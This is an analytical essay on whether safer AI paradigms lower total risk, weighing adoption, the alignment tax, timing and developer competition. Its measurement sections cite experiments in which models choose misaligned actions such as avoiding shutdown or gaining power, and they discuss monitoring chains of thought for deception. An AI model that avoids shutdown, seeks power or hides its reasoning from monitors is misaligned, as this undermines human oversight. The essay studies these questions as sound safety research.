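# Does a safer kind of AI lower total risk? How to count adoption, cost, timing and spread

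## Why a safer kind of AI may not lower total risk

Some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) may be much safer than others. Researchers who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, have therefore looked for kinds that are less dangerous by design. At various times they have argued for digital copies of human brains, for language models like those behind today's chatbots and, more recently, for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

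Even if one of these claims is right, backing the approach may not make the world safer, because other people will go on building other systems. The safer approach might replace dangerous AI, or it might exist alongside it. It might cost so much that only the most careful developers use it, or it might bring powerful AI forward by some years. Hubinger (2020) describes the extreme case in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He points out that a proposal to do nothing has no chance of directly causing a catastrophe but is still unacceptable, because it leaves everything as it would have been by default.

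### The terms

A paradigm here means a general way of building AI systems. The field has already been through one large change of paradigm, which Ord describes in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk on how the risks to humanity's future had shifted. Around 2019 the leading work towards general AI was on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaStar. Developers trained these by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, the developer scores the result, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting programs pushed towards victory whatever the opponent did. They were AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose each action based on what happened after the last.

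Five years later the leading systems were language models, which learn by predicting text. Ord estimated that they trained on something like a trillion words, including encyclopedias, textbooks and novels. A language model is not inherently an agent, because producing a plausible continuation of a passage doesn't require it to pursue a goal. Ord also thought this text mattered for safety, because so much human writing describes how people treat one another and how others judge them for it. Game-playing systems had no such source of information about human values. He thought that with language models the difficulty had moved from informing the system about ethics to making it care about ethics.

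He added that people would probably manage to make powerful agents out of language models, and they have. Developers now routinely train a language model further by reinforcement learning, give it tools and set it a task. So knowing a system's paradigm is only of limited help in judging how dangerous it is.

Intrinsic risk is the chance that a system built in a given paradigm causes catastrophe, at a stated level of capability and in a stated use. A weak system is safe because it is weak, so comparing it with a strong system from another paradigm doesn't show which paradigm is safer. The use matters too, because the same model poses a different risk when it answers a chemist's questions than when it runs a laboratory unattended.

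Total risk is the chance of catastrophe from all the AI systems the world builds and uses, whatever their paradigm. A funder, a government or a researcher choosing a career presumably wants to lower this total. Intrinsic risk is only one contribution to it.

To tell whether promoting a safer paradigm lowered total risk, we have to compare the resulting world with a baseline, which is what would have been built, by whom and when, if nobody had promoted it. The present state of the world is the wrong baseline because the world would have kept changing anyway, and a safer paradigm may already have been on its way.

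The last term is the displacement ratio, the number of units of riskier AI activity that disappear for each unit of safer activity added. If ten organisations take up the safer approach and four of them give up a riskier one to do so, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of zero means the safer activity replaced no riskier activity. The ratio can be negative if work on the safer approach increases riskier activity.

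### An early case: whole brain emulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His candidate for the safer technology was whole brain emulation, which would involve scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail and running a computer model of it to produce a digital mind that behaves like the person. Bostrom asked whether it would be good for emulations to arrive before AI that programmers had designed from scratch.

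*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives three considerations in favour of emulation, along with Bostrom's doubts about each. First, we understand human performance better than that of a novel AI, but we have less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and designers can build an AI to be understood. Second, emulations would inherit human values, but preserving someone's values may require a more faithful copy than producing a useful worker does, and human values are not always reassuring. Third, the transition might be slower, which would help with control. However, it isn't obvious why it should be slower, and a slow transition makes it more likely that many competing powers emerge, which Bostrom counted as a danger.

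His larger doubt was that somebody could still build AI from scratch after emulations arrived. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions when it might have gone through only one. According to the guide, emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but its effect on total risk is unclear once the transition to AI is added. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reads Bostrom as ultimately leaning towards AI first, because designed AI could become more capable than emulations, so humanity must face that transition in any case, and an earlier emulation transition would add another hazard.

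Eth disagrees with the conclusion, arguing that emulations would change the odds of the later transition. They could think much faster than biological people, society could choose unusually able and ethical people to copy, and psychologists already know something about screening people for antisocial tendencies. If a team of such minds could not build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon says that a country four years ahead of its rivals, running emulations at a thousand times human speed, would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. But Salamon agrees with Bostrom that emulation is not a stable end state, since simulated researchers could also design AI sooner. Eth concedes that if market forces decide who gets copied,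 profitability may count for more than ethics, and that a fiercely competitive economy of emulations might race harder towards AI.

Some invented numbers help illustrate the disagreement. Suppose AI designed by unaided humans carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the arrival of emulations carries a 2% risk. Developing emulations first then lowers total risk only if they bring the risk of the later AI transition below about 18.4%, because at that level the chance of surviving both steps is 0.98 × 0.816, or about 80%, the same as without emulations. This requires a reduction of only about 1.6 percentage points, so if Eth is even roughly right about what fast, careful digital minds could do, developing emulations first looks better.

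There is a further difficulty, however, and it seems to me the more instructive one for judging any safer paradigm.

The research that leads to emulation also leads to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person. Bostrom regarded this as the most dangerous of the routes. Eth explains that neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align with anyone's intentions, and that it would lack the compassion and other safeguards of a faithful copy of a person. Eth plots expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve, in which safety falls before it rises. On this curve, a programme that aims for emulation but stops short produces AI that is expected to be less safe than AI designed from scratch.

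Salamon lists the inputs to emulation as computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also speed up brain-like (neuromorphic) AI. She was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Using the same invented numbers, suppose emulations would halve the later AI risk to 10%, so that the whole emulation route carries a risk of 11.8%, and suppose neuromorphic AI carries a risk of 30%. Funding emulation then raises expected risk above the original 20% if the chance that it delivers neuromorphic AI first is above roughly 45%, even though emulation itself is as safe as its supporters hoped.

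Eth favours speeding up emulation only in ways that raise the chance that it comes first without raising the chance that neuromorphic AI does. He proposes work on nanoscale neural probes, which he thinks are nearly essential to emulation. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) likewise concludes that the danger probably depends on the order of the research that precedes emulation. They think emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual.

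Emulation has not become a serious competitor to AI. As of 2026, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal models a tiny roundworm and cannot learn. The dispute is still useful because everyone in it could accept that emulations might be safer than designed AI. They disagreed about what emulation would replace, what would follow it and what else the research would produce.

### What has to be estimated

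A judgement about total risk needs at least these entries:

- Risk at equal capability: how likely the safer system is to cause catastrophe, compared with a rival that can do the same things.
- Cost: what the safer approach demands in money, time or lost performance, which researchers call the alignment tax.
- Adoption: who takes the approach up, and what they stop doing when they do.
- Risk as actually used: how dangerous the system is after customers and competitors have modified it, connected it to tools and pushed it for results.
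- Timing: whether the approach brings powerful AI sooner or later.
- Spread: which other developers gain capability from the work.
- Protective use: whether the safer system can help to guard against more dangerous ones.

Adoption, cost, timing and spread affect one another. A high cost reduces adoption, and efforts to lower the cost may remove whatever made the system safe. Timing and spread can raise total risk even when every copy of the safer system behaves perfectly.

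The entries come from the literature, but there does not seem to be an agreed formula for combining them. Hubinger's comparison is among the more systematic. He assesses each proposal on outer alignment (whether the training objective is one we would want a system to pursue), inner alignment (whether training produces a system that pursues it), training competitiveness (whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing the lead) and performance competitiveness (whether the finished system does the jobs people want done). He does not add these assessments up. He covers only proposals within the machine learning of the time, and expressly leaves out attempts to find a fundamentally different and safer approach to AI. The arithmetic below is therefore one simple way to combine the entries, and every number in it is illustrative.

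### The break-even point

In the simplest case, risks are small enough to add. Let r_S be the risk from one unit of safer activity, r_U the risk from one unit of the riskier activity it might displace, and d the displacement ratio. A unit could be one developer running its most capable systems for a year.

Now add N units of safer activity. They contribute N × r_S of new risk. They also remove d × N units of the riskier activity, and with them d × N × r_U of risk. The change in total risk is

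N × (r_S − d × r_U).

This is negative, so that total risk falls, only when

d > r_S / r_U.

The condition does not depend on N. Promoting the approach on a larger scale therefore makes the effect bigger, but it does not make a harmful effect helpful unless it also changes the displacement ratio or the risks themselves.

If the safer activity carries a risk of 1% per unit and the riskier activity 5%, the ratio must exceed 0.2 for total risk to fall, meaning that 100 new units of the safer activity must remove more than 20 units of the riskier one. At a ratio of 0.5, each new unit lowers total risk by 1.5 percentage points. At 0.1, each new unit raises it by 0.5 points. At −0.1, each new unit raises it by 1.5 points, because the safer activity also stimulates a little of the riskier one, as emulation research might stimulate neuromorphic AI.

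A threshold of 0.2 is low, but it applies only if the new approach really is five times safer. The threshold rises quickly as that advantage shrinks. If the safer system turns out to carry a 3% risk in use, the displacement ratio must exceed 0.6. If it is no safer than the old system, each new unit must displace more than one old unit.

r_U is the risk of the activity that actually disappears, not the average across the industry. The developers most willing to adopt a safer approach may well be those who were already careful. If their previous systems carried a risk of 2% rather than 5%, the break-even ratio is 0.5. An analyst who used the industry average would credit the safer approach with removing risk that still comes from developers who didn't switch.

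The displacement ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the safer method takes twice as much computing power for the same work. A developer that switches and keeps its output constant adds two units of computing power for each one it removes, a ratio of 0.5, but adds one unit of completed work for each one it removes, a ratio of 1. Either measure works if the risks are expressed per unit of the same thing. Combining a displacement ratio based on spending with risks based on completed tasks gives a meaningless answer.

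### When one failure is enough

Adding developers' risks together works when the risks are small and few. It overstates the total when several developers each carry a substantial risk and a single catastrophe would be final, because the sum double-counts futures in which two developers fail. Multiplying the developers' chances of avoiding catastrophe and subtracting the result from one corrects this.

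If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%, which leaves a total risk of 22.6%. If three of them switch to an approach with a 1% risk, the total falls to 12.4%. If all five switch, it falls to 4.9%. But if nobody switches and three new developers enter with the same 1% approach, the total rises to 24.9%.

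| Illustrative case | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers at 5% | 22.6% | 5% |
| Three of the five switch to 1% | 12.4% | 5% |
| All five switch to 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Three newcomers at 1%, nobody switches | 24.9% | 5% |
| Three newcomers at 1%, one of the five closes | 21.0% | 5% |

The break-even ratio barely changes under the new method. If five newcomers with a 1% risk each drive one developer with a 5% risk out of business, a ratio of exactly 0.2, total risk ends at 22.5%, close to where it started.

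In this example, once three developers have switched, persuading a fourth lowers total risk more than perfecting the safer approach. The two developers that haven't switched carry a combined risk of 9.8%, which is most of the 12.4% total. Removing all risk from the safer approach would therefore lower the total only to 9.8%, while persuading a fourth developer to adopt the imperfect version would lower it to 8.7%. For the same reason, a 2% approach that all five developers adopt gives a total of 9.6%, slightly better than a flawless approach that only three adopt, although a researcher comparing intrinsic risk alone would prefer the flawless one.

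These figures assume that developers' failures are independent, which is probably wrong. Developers copy one another's methods, train on overlapping data, hire from the same pool of people and may rely on the same faulty safety test. In the extreme case, any circumstances that would cause a 1% system to fail would also cause every 5% system to fail, and the 5% systems would all fail together or not at all. Total risk would then equal the risk from the most dangerous developer, as in the right-hand column of the table. It would start much lower than under independence, but would stay at 5% until the last developer switched.

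The real situation is presumably somewhere between the columns. The more strongly developers' failures are correlated, the less early adoption of a safer approach lowers total risk, and the more that risk depends on the developers who haven't adopted it. Correlation also reduces the harm from newcomers, because a careful entrant adds little to a danger that existing developers already pose.

Correlation can also come from uncertainty about the safer paradigm itself. A risk estimate of 1% for one developer might mean that every such system carries a separate 1% chance of going wrong. Or it might mean a 90% chance that the whole idea is sound and a 10% chance that it contains a flaw which gives each system a 10% risk. The total risk for five developers is similar in both cases, at 4.9% in the first and 4.1% in the second. But testing is more valuable in the second case, because only there could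 early research find a shared flaw and prevent all five developers from building on it.

### The choice of baseline

Every calculation so far has assumed a baseline of five developers at 5%. In practice, nobody observes the baseline, because we see only the world in which the safer approach received support. We have to guess what would have happened without that support, and whether the approach seems to lower total risk can depend on that guess.

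Suppose a foundation has promoted an approach to AI that carries a 1% risk of failure per developer. Three developers use it, and two others use an approach that carries a 5% risk each. If failures are independent, total risk is 12.4%. Whether the foundation lowered total risk depends on what the three developers would otherwise have done.

| What the three developers would have done instead (illustrative) | Total risk without the promotion | Effect of the promotion |
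|---|---|---|
| Used the 5% approach | 22.6% | Down 10.2 points |
| Used the 1% approach anyway | 12.4% | None |
| Built nothing | 9.8% | Up 2.7 points |
| Used a different approach with a 0.5% risk | 11.1% | Up 1.3 points |

Supporters of the safer approach tend to imagine the top row, where it displaces something worse, while critics imagine developers who entered the field only because the approach looked respectable. The two sides can agree about every technical property of the system and still disagree about whether promoting it was a mistake.

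In a 2023 online debate, AI safety researchers discussed whether evaluators should publish what they learn about the abilities of language-model agents (language models set up to pursue a task over many steps), since the information might also help people build better ones. One commenter argued that the researchers should first ask what people would try anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent whose anonymous maker had instructed it to destroy humanity. If people were going to build such an agent soon, the commenter thought, then imitating it beforehand, gradually and in a controlled setting, was clearly an improvement. But building a better version that nobody would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea.

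With this ordering, we can settle some cases without resolving the harder disputes. The commenter doubted that future language-model agents would be as easy to understand as their defenders expected, but thought the argument for testing ChaosGPT held regardless. As the same commenter acknowledged, we don't know in advance what people will try, though evidence can narrow the range. If several groups arrive at an idea independently, that suggests it would have come without any particular promoter. An approach that needs years of unprofitable research and has a single sponsor is more likely to depend on that sponsor. Few cases will be that clear, and for the rest it is more honest to give the result under two or three baselines than to choose one.

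Developers can also make "it would have happened anyway" true by believing it. In the example of five developers who each carry a 5% risk, each can say that withdrawing alone would lower total risk only from 22.6% to 18.5%, or not at all if a rival took over its work. If all five reason this way, all five continue, although stopping together would have removed the whole risk. One developer's decision therefore needs a different baseline from an agreement among all of them. The commenter raised this problem too, but thought it mattered little for ChaosGPT, since somebody was going to build that whatever the large companies did. That reasoning applies less to a paradigm that only a few well-funded groups could develop, where each group's expectations about the others may make up most of the baseline.

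## Measuring what the safer approach costs

In the examples so far, a developer could swap a 5% approach for a 1% one without giving anything up. Real safety methods usually carry an alignment tax, or safety tax, meaning that the resulting system takes more resources than an equally capable unaligned one.

The earliest reference in the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax is a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. He argued that a careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than a rival that cut every corner, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing power. He reasoned from other fields where one failure is very expensive, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch. Wiktionary traces the term itself to an August 2019 talk by the alignment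 researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021) with the first study of whether aligned language models are weaker than raw ones.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, describes the two extremes of this tax. If the tax is zero, aligning a system loses no performance, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. If the tax is at its maximum, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so alignment is impossible in practice and the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

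Christiano distinguished two ways to respond to the tax. Companies and governments can pay it, either because someone has persuaded them to or because they have agreed to do so together. Researchers can also reduce it, either by making today's algorithms easier to align or by advancing other algorithms that are already easier to align. Promoting a safer paradigm is an attempt at the second kind of reduction, and it works only if making the new paradigm safe carries a lower tax than making the old one safe would have.

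The tax should exclude some of the work needed to make a system function properly. According to a newsletter summary posted under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, he applied the tax to alignment, meaning whether the system is trying to do what its operators want, and not to competence. Excluding competence is sensible because even a careless developer wants a system that makes few mistakes, and would do that work anyway.

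### Lost performance, extra work and delay

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by Jan Leike of OpenAI that was available by January 2023, divides the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. The performance tax is how much less capable the aligned model is than the unaligned one. The development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a raw trained model aligned enough to release.

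InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, incurred all three. OpenAI made it by further training the language model GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings so that it would follow instructions. Its scores on some standard tests of question answering and translation fell during this training, although mixing in some of the original training text recovered most of the loss. Leike roughly guessed that the project cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, but by the time of the essay OpenAI could do it fairly well in three months by reusing much of the code and data.

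On prompts from OpenAI's public test site, human judges nevertheless preferred, on average, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the GPT-3 prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT's tax was therefore small when measured by benchmarks but heavily negative when measured by what customers wanted. Leike's explanation is that a raw language model is hard to use because it isn't trained to help. He adds that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

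A developer in 2026 could not count on the advantage InstructGPT had, because InstructGPT was compared with a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and every serious competitor now trains its models to do so. The tax on a further safety measure has to be measured against those competitors' models, much as the effect on total risk depends on the baseline.

Leike also suggested a common unit for performance taxes, the extra computing power (compute) the aligned model needs when answering to match the unaligned model's performance. If developers must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In his other example, a model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and he counts this as a 40% tax. Counted like the first example, it should be 30%, since a tenth of the tasks each need three additional answers.

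The tolerable size of the tax depends on how the AI is used. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a product in a competitive market, but that a much higher tax could be tolerable for AI systems doing alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11%.

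### Cheap to build or good at the job

Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness divide the costs differently from Leike's categories. Training competitiveness covers most of Leike's development costs and delays, while performance competitiveness concerns only the finished system.

A proposal called microscope AI does much better on one measure than on the other. Developers would train a model purely to predict data, while using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) to check that it was not pursuing any goal. They would then use the same tools to find out what the model had learned about the data, and people, never the model itself, would act on that knowledge. Hubinger thought training competitiveness was likely to be good at the first step, since developers had already trained language models such as GPT-2 to be strong predictors at a competitive cost,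 but extracting the knowledge was less certain.

The larger doubt was about performance competitiveness. Microscope AI could probably help a chief executive or a research director, who makes a few important decisions and has time to study each one. It could not make the many minor decisions that aren't worth a person's time, and it could not control a robot's hands. Leike's unit can't measure the tax here, because no amount of extra compute will make the system act. For those jobs the tax is at LessWrong's maximum, even if the system costs no more to train than a rival.

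A safer approach can also perform well but be expensive to train. Hubinger considered training agents by reinforcement learning in elaborate environments that reward honesty and cooperation. If this worked, the agents might do everything customers wanted, but such environments are hard to simulate, so training could cost far more than ordinary language modelling.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) keeps the distinction when examining a plan to get useful work out of systems that only predict. It considers how hard the desired predictor would be to train, and whether it would then perform competitively with other kinds of model. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* also treats date separately. It rates methods for teaching AI human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because they are probably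 harder to get right and would therefore arrive later.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent measurements concern reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests. They tried two sets of 1,000 examples. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one set and a long chain of thought in the other, called SafeChain. They then tested accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks and used an automated judge to count harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

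| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After training on short refusals as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After training on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it also erased slightly more than the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The development tax was negligible in both cases, since the training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Counting only the money would therefore miss the loss in performance.

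The drop in test scores varied a good deal between models. On a second model, SafeChain lowered the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On a third, the score fell 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the second model lost little because SafeChain's text came from a closely related model.

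Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, or zero if performance holds or improves. It presents a training method meant to keep the tax at zero. Other researchers have frozen the parameters that matter most for reasoning while training the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier mitigations had helped but still left a slight loss.

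All of these figures measure what is lost by making a model refuse harmful requests, not what would be lost by making a catastrophe less likely. The example of a harmful question in Huang and colleagues' paper is a request for a Spanish swear word. A model that refuses it may be no less likely to escape human control.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable bears more directly on loss of control, because people or other AI systems can check the chain of thought for signs of deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more compute to answer and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company's summary gives no typical figure for this tax and leaves out waiting time, which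 could matter to customers if the smaller model has to write far more before it answers.

Other groups have built interpretability into the model from the start. The reported costs are mostly small, though they come in different units and are hard to compare:

- *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a "modest interpretability tax" for a model about the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and says that a performance gap remains.
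- *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a model for matching images with text that performs about as well as the ordinary version. The interpretable layer adds 14% to the parameters of the part that processes images, and the memory of the available chips limited how large the researchers could make it.
- *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares ordinary models with models in which most connections are zero. At a similar level of prediction error, the parts of the network responsible for a simple task were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models, and so easier to study.
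- *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds only a small, fixed change in how performance improves with compute, over a thousandfold range.

The weight-sparse result shows a benefit but doesn't measure any extra resources needed to get it. The models compared have the same prediction error, so the comparison can't show a loss in performance. Any penalty would appear in the compute and model size needed to reach that error.

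The most favourable result comes from changing the text that a model first learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, they added about 1% of synthetic text, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, for example because it would help the model avoid shutdown or gain power. The added text reduced how often the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. A large difference remained after both models received the same further training as assistants.

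The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%. When the researchers added the text only at the end, in an extra billion tokens of training, the average was 47% and much of the improvement in behaviour remained. The extra training is less than 0.2% of the original run. Not counting the work of generating the text, the development cost and the delay therefore look small.

### Why measured costs can mislead

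Tice and colleagues conclude that the tax is minimal, but the average hides larger losses on some tests. One benchmark, PIQA, offers two answers to each question, so a model that guesses scores 50%. A fall from 66% to 55% on it removed about two thirds of the model's margin over guessing. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the two versions that received the text late scored 47% against the ordinary model's 53%, although the researchers described scores there as largely consistent. Every version scored about 10% on a test of obscure facts, and including a test that all the models fail makes the average loss look smaller. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers could train each model only once, and some of these differences may be due to chance.

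Easy tests can also hide a loss of ability. On MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, s1.1-32B scored 91.6% before safety training and 87.4% after training with SafeChain. The score fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers rose by half, from 8.4% to 12.6%. If both versions had scored 100%, the test would have shown no loss, even if the model had become worse at harder problems. Small tests can exaggerate a loss. On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, which has only 30 questions, the score fell from 40% to 30%. That is a difference of three problems, but it accounts for almost half of SafeChain's average loss.

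Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that worry people, and it is not obvious which way this biases the results. Leike pointed out that most of the work of aligning InstructGPT would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so this kind of overhead shrinks relative to the total as models grow. Other overhead grows with scale, including the extra compute needed to make up for a small, fixed penalty to the exponent that relates prediction error to compute. Suppose that error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05 for an ordinary model and −0.049 for an interpretable one, and that the two have equal error at the same starting compute. After a thousandfold increase in the ordinary model's compute, the interpretable model needs 15% more compute to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs 33% more.

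*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* checked its small-scale trends against a larger, 8-billion-parameter model and predicted its error to within 0.11 nats (the unit of error). That is encouraging, but it may not be precise enough to show how much extra compute the safer approach needs. On an illustrative curve with the ordinary exponent above and an error of 2.5 nats, a difference of 0.11 nats corresponds to more than a doubling of compute.

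Developers may also have to give up more for safety over time because the safety problem itself gets harder. Leike expected present methods to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to judge. Developers would then need AI systems to help evaluate the answers, and the tools for doing this well did not yet exist. Speeding up today's procedure would not prevent the delay while those tools are developed. OpenAI also notes that larger models have more room to think internally, outside the chain of thought, so developers who choose a smaller model for its readable reasoning may give up more capability as the largest models improve.

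Finally, the people who measure a tax are often the people who invented the method. They choose the model, the tests and the comparison, and they know how to make their own method work, so their results can favor it without any dishonesty. The SafeChain paper reported that its method improved reasoning on some benchmarks, whereas Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs. The outcome could depend on the model and on how hard the researchers trained it, so the original result may still be right. But the disagreement suggests that a method's first reported tax should count as provisional until another group has tried to reproduce it.

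### Converting a cost into months

It is more useful to count the months until the safer system can do what its rivals can do now than to give a percentage, which doesn't show how far behind a careful developer would fall.

If the tax takes the form of extra training compute, the conversion needs a rate of growth. Let t be the extra compute as a fraction, so that a 30% tax is 0.3, and let g be the factor by which the leading developers' effective compute grows in a year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A developer with the same resources as its rivals is then behind by

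12 × log(1 + t) / log(g) months.

| Extra compute for the same performance | Months behind if effective compute triples each year (illustrative) | Months behind if it grows tenfold each year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 900% | 25 | 12 |

The same tax causes a shorter delay when progress is faster, although more progress happens in each month of delay. An analyst should therefore use the latest measured rate, because a rate from a slower period would exaggerate the delay. The formula also assumes that growth is steady, that compute is what limits progress, and that the tax percentage stays constant as systems grow. If the tax applies to answering questions rather than to training, g should be the factor by which the price of a given level of performance falls in a year. The result is then the time until the safer system costs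 what its rivals cost today.

Lost benchmark points are simpler to convert into months of delay. The delay is the number of points lost divided by the points that leading systems gain on the same test in a year, multiplied by 12. If the average of the three reasoning benchmarks were rising by 24 points a year (an illustrative figure), SafeChain's 7.1-point loss would put a developer about three and a half months behind, and the 30.9-point loss from short refusals would put it more than 15 months behind. The rate has to come from models with similar scores, because progress on a benchmark slows as scores approach the maximum.

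An approach fails Hubinger's test of training competitiveness if it would delay the team that has to adopt it by longer than that team's lead. OpenAI released o1, the first large reasoning model, in September 2024, and held its lead for about four months, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Huang and colleagues describe R1 as equal to o1 on benchmarks. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a 30% tax would have used up about a third of that lead, and a 100% tax nearly all of it.

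Delays in testing and release are already measured in months, so an analyst can add them directly, counting only the time that a less careful rival would not also need. Not all of InstructGPT's three-month procedure would count today, because rivals go through something similar to make a model useful. A developer can accept a loss in performance or pay for the compute to restore it. The tax is the cheaper of these two options, so the analyst should not add them together.

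Some losses from using a safer system can't be expressed as a delay. A system that never acts on its own can't do a job that consists of acting, however long its users wait. For a proposal like microscope AI, any account of the losses has to include a list of the jobs it can't take over from riskier systems.

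## Predicting whether developers will switch

A tax that puts a developer three months behind matters only if a rival is close enough to take advantage of it. If one is, the developer that adopts the safer approach releases its product later, or sells a weaker one, and loses customers to the rival that kept the riskier approach. The lost revenue would have paid for the next system, so the gap may grow. Most of the benefit of the developer's caution goes to other people, because a catastrophe would have hurt everyone. The developer compares the business it would lose with its small share of the benefit, and declines to switch. Its rivals make the same comparison, even though all of them may want the whole industry to adopt the safer approach.

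### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100 units of profit. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one adopts the safer approach, the tax shifts 20 units of its profit to its rival. Each developer that keeps the riskier approach also adds an expected accident loss of 15 units for each of them. The safer approach causes no accidents. These numbers are illustrative.

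| | B adopts | B keeps the riskier approach |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 15, B gets 55 |
| **A keeps the riskier approach** | A gets 55, B gets 15 | A gets 20, B gets 20 |

Both developers do better if both adopt the safer approach (50 each) than if neither does (20 each). But whatever B does, A gets 5 more by keeping the riskier approach (55 instead of 50 if B adopts, 20 instead of 15 if B doesn't), and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer adopts, which is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

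A gains from holding out because it wins 20 units of business and bears only 15 units of the accident loss it causes. A ignores the other 15, which fall on B. Adoption becomes stable if the tax drops below 15 or if holding out carries an extra private cost of more than 5. With a tax of 10, a lone holdout gets 60 − 15 = 45, less than the 50 it would get by adopting. With the original tax and a private cost of 10, perhaps from lawsuits or lost reputation, it also gets 45 (70 − 15 − 10). In both cases, adopting is also better when the rival hasn't adopted, so the developers would switch without any agreement.

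Adoption changes abruptly as the tax falls. If researchers cut it from 40 to 20, adoption would not change, but a further cut to 10 would make both developers switch. Real developers differ, which would make the change more gradual, but a forecast that assumes adoption rises in proportion to every fall in the tax could still be badly wrong.

A slightly different market gives two stable outcomes. Suppose a lone holdout wins only 10 units of business, because some customers avoid it, while a lone adopter still loses 20. The holdout now gets 45 and the lone adopter 15. Neither developer wants to switch back once both have adopted, and neither wants to adopt first. A does better by adopting only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to adopt. A credible promise from B could therefore lead both to adopt, whereas in the original game a promise that B could break would change nothing.

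### How much safety a race leaves

Developers can also cut safety by degrees. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

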